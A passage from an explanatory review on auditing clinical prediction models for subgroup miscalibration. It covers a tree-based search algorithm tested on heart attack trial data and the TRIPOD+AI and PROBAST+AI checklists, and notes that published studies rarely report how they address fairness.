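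In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real mismatch, the algorithm made a split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When the model overstated the odds by 65% for patients in two overlapping groups, each containing half of the patients, the algorithm detected the mismatch 94% of the time. When the model overstated those odds by 13%, the algorithm identified the characteristics responsible in only 6% of simulations.

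The researchers then applied the algorithm to 30,510 patients from a heart attack trial. They built six models of 30-day mortality on 20% of the data, searched for groups in another 60%, and kept the last 20% for checking. The six models had similar AUCs, from about 0.78 to 0.82, but were poorly calibrated for some groups. One regression model underestimated the risk of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had a prolonged time to relief and no earlier cardiovascular disease.

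When the researchers assigned the held-out patients to the same groups, the groups' errors correlated strongly with those from the search, which is good evidence that the larger groups are real. The researchers suggest a minimum group size of 50, but at a mortality of about 7%, a group that size would have only three or four deaths. The standard error of its death rate would be 3.6 percentage points, about half the rate. They treat the group estimates as exploratory because the algorithm chooses groups for their large errors and controls false positives at each split, not across the whole tree.

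*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) examines a related problem, patient groups for which different models disagree. The broad group of patients with cardiac diagnoses gave the strongest signal with an adequate sample, while estimates for smaller combinations were less certain. The study recommends that audits report their statistical power and how they corrected for multiple comparisons, and cautions that disagreement between models does not prove that either is biased or unsafe.

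### What the reporting guidelines ask

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of what a study of a prediction model should report, which journals and reviewers can use to examine such work. Authors should describe how they chose the initial predictors, any selection before model building, and how and when they measured each predictor. They should also justify the sample size, describe any methods used to address fairness, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. The checklist covers only reporting, not how to build a model.

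*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen et al., 2025) is a tool for judging the quality and risk of bias of clinical prediction models. Reviewers use it to check whether researchers defined, measured and processed predictors similarly for all participants, without knowing the outcomes, and whether the predictors would be available when the model is used. A hospital that applied it would have reason to question HbA1c results from different laboratory methods, and to reject total catheter days as a predictor of infection because the total is not yet known when the prediction is made. Reviewers also check for data leakage, including errors such as oversampling before setting test patients aside.

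The tool's summary has no separate question about subgroup results, although Moons and colleagues included fairness in the guidance for every part of the tool. Neither checklist has a question about how much a model relies on each feature in each group.

Published studies seem to describe their predictors much better than they address fairness. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies*, a review of cancer research, found that every included study defined its predictors and justified the choice. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* scored nine studies in which language models extracted facts from breast cancer pathology reports. All nine fully reported their predictors, but only one fully reported its approach to fairness and six did not mention it. These studies extracted information instead of predicting risk, so they are weak evidence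 about clinical prediction models.

The findings are worse for prediction studies in general. Moons and colleagues cite reviews that consistently found most studies of AI prediction models poorly conducted and reported. None of these findings measures how often authors report performance by subgroup, but some recent studies still omit it. Jamalinia and colleagues did so for their pooled fatty liver model, two years after the TRIPOD+AI checklist appeared. A scoring system in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) could help reviewers compare how fully studies in different fields report their models.

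Even full compliance would not reveal every wrong weight. For example, checking calibration by race would have revealed the wrong baselines in the race-blind colorectal model, but not the wrong weight on family history.
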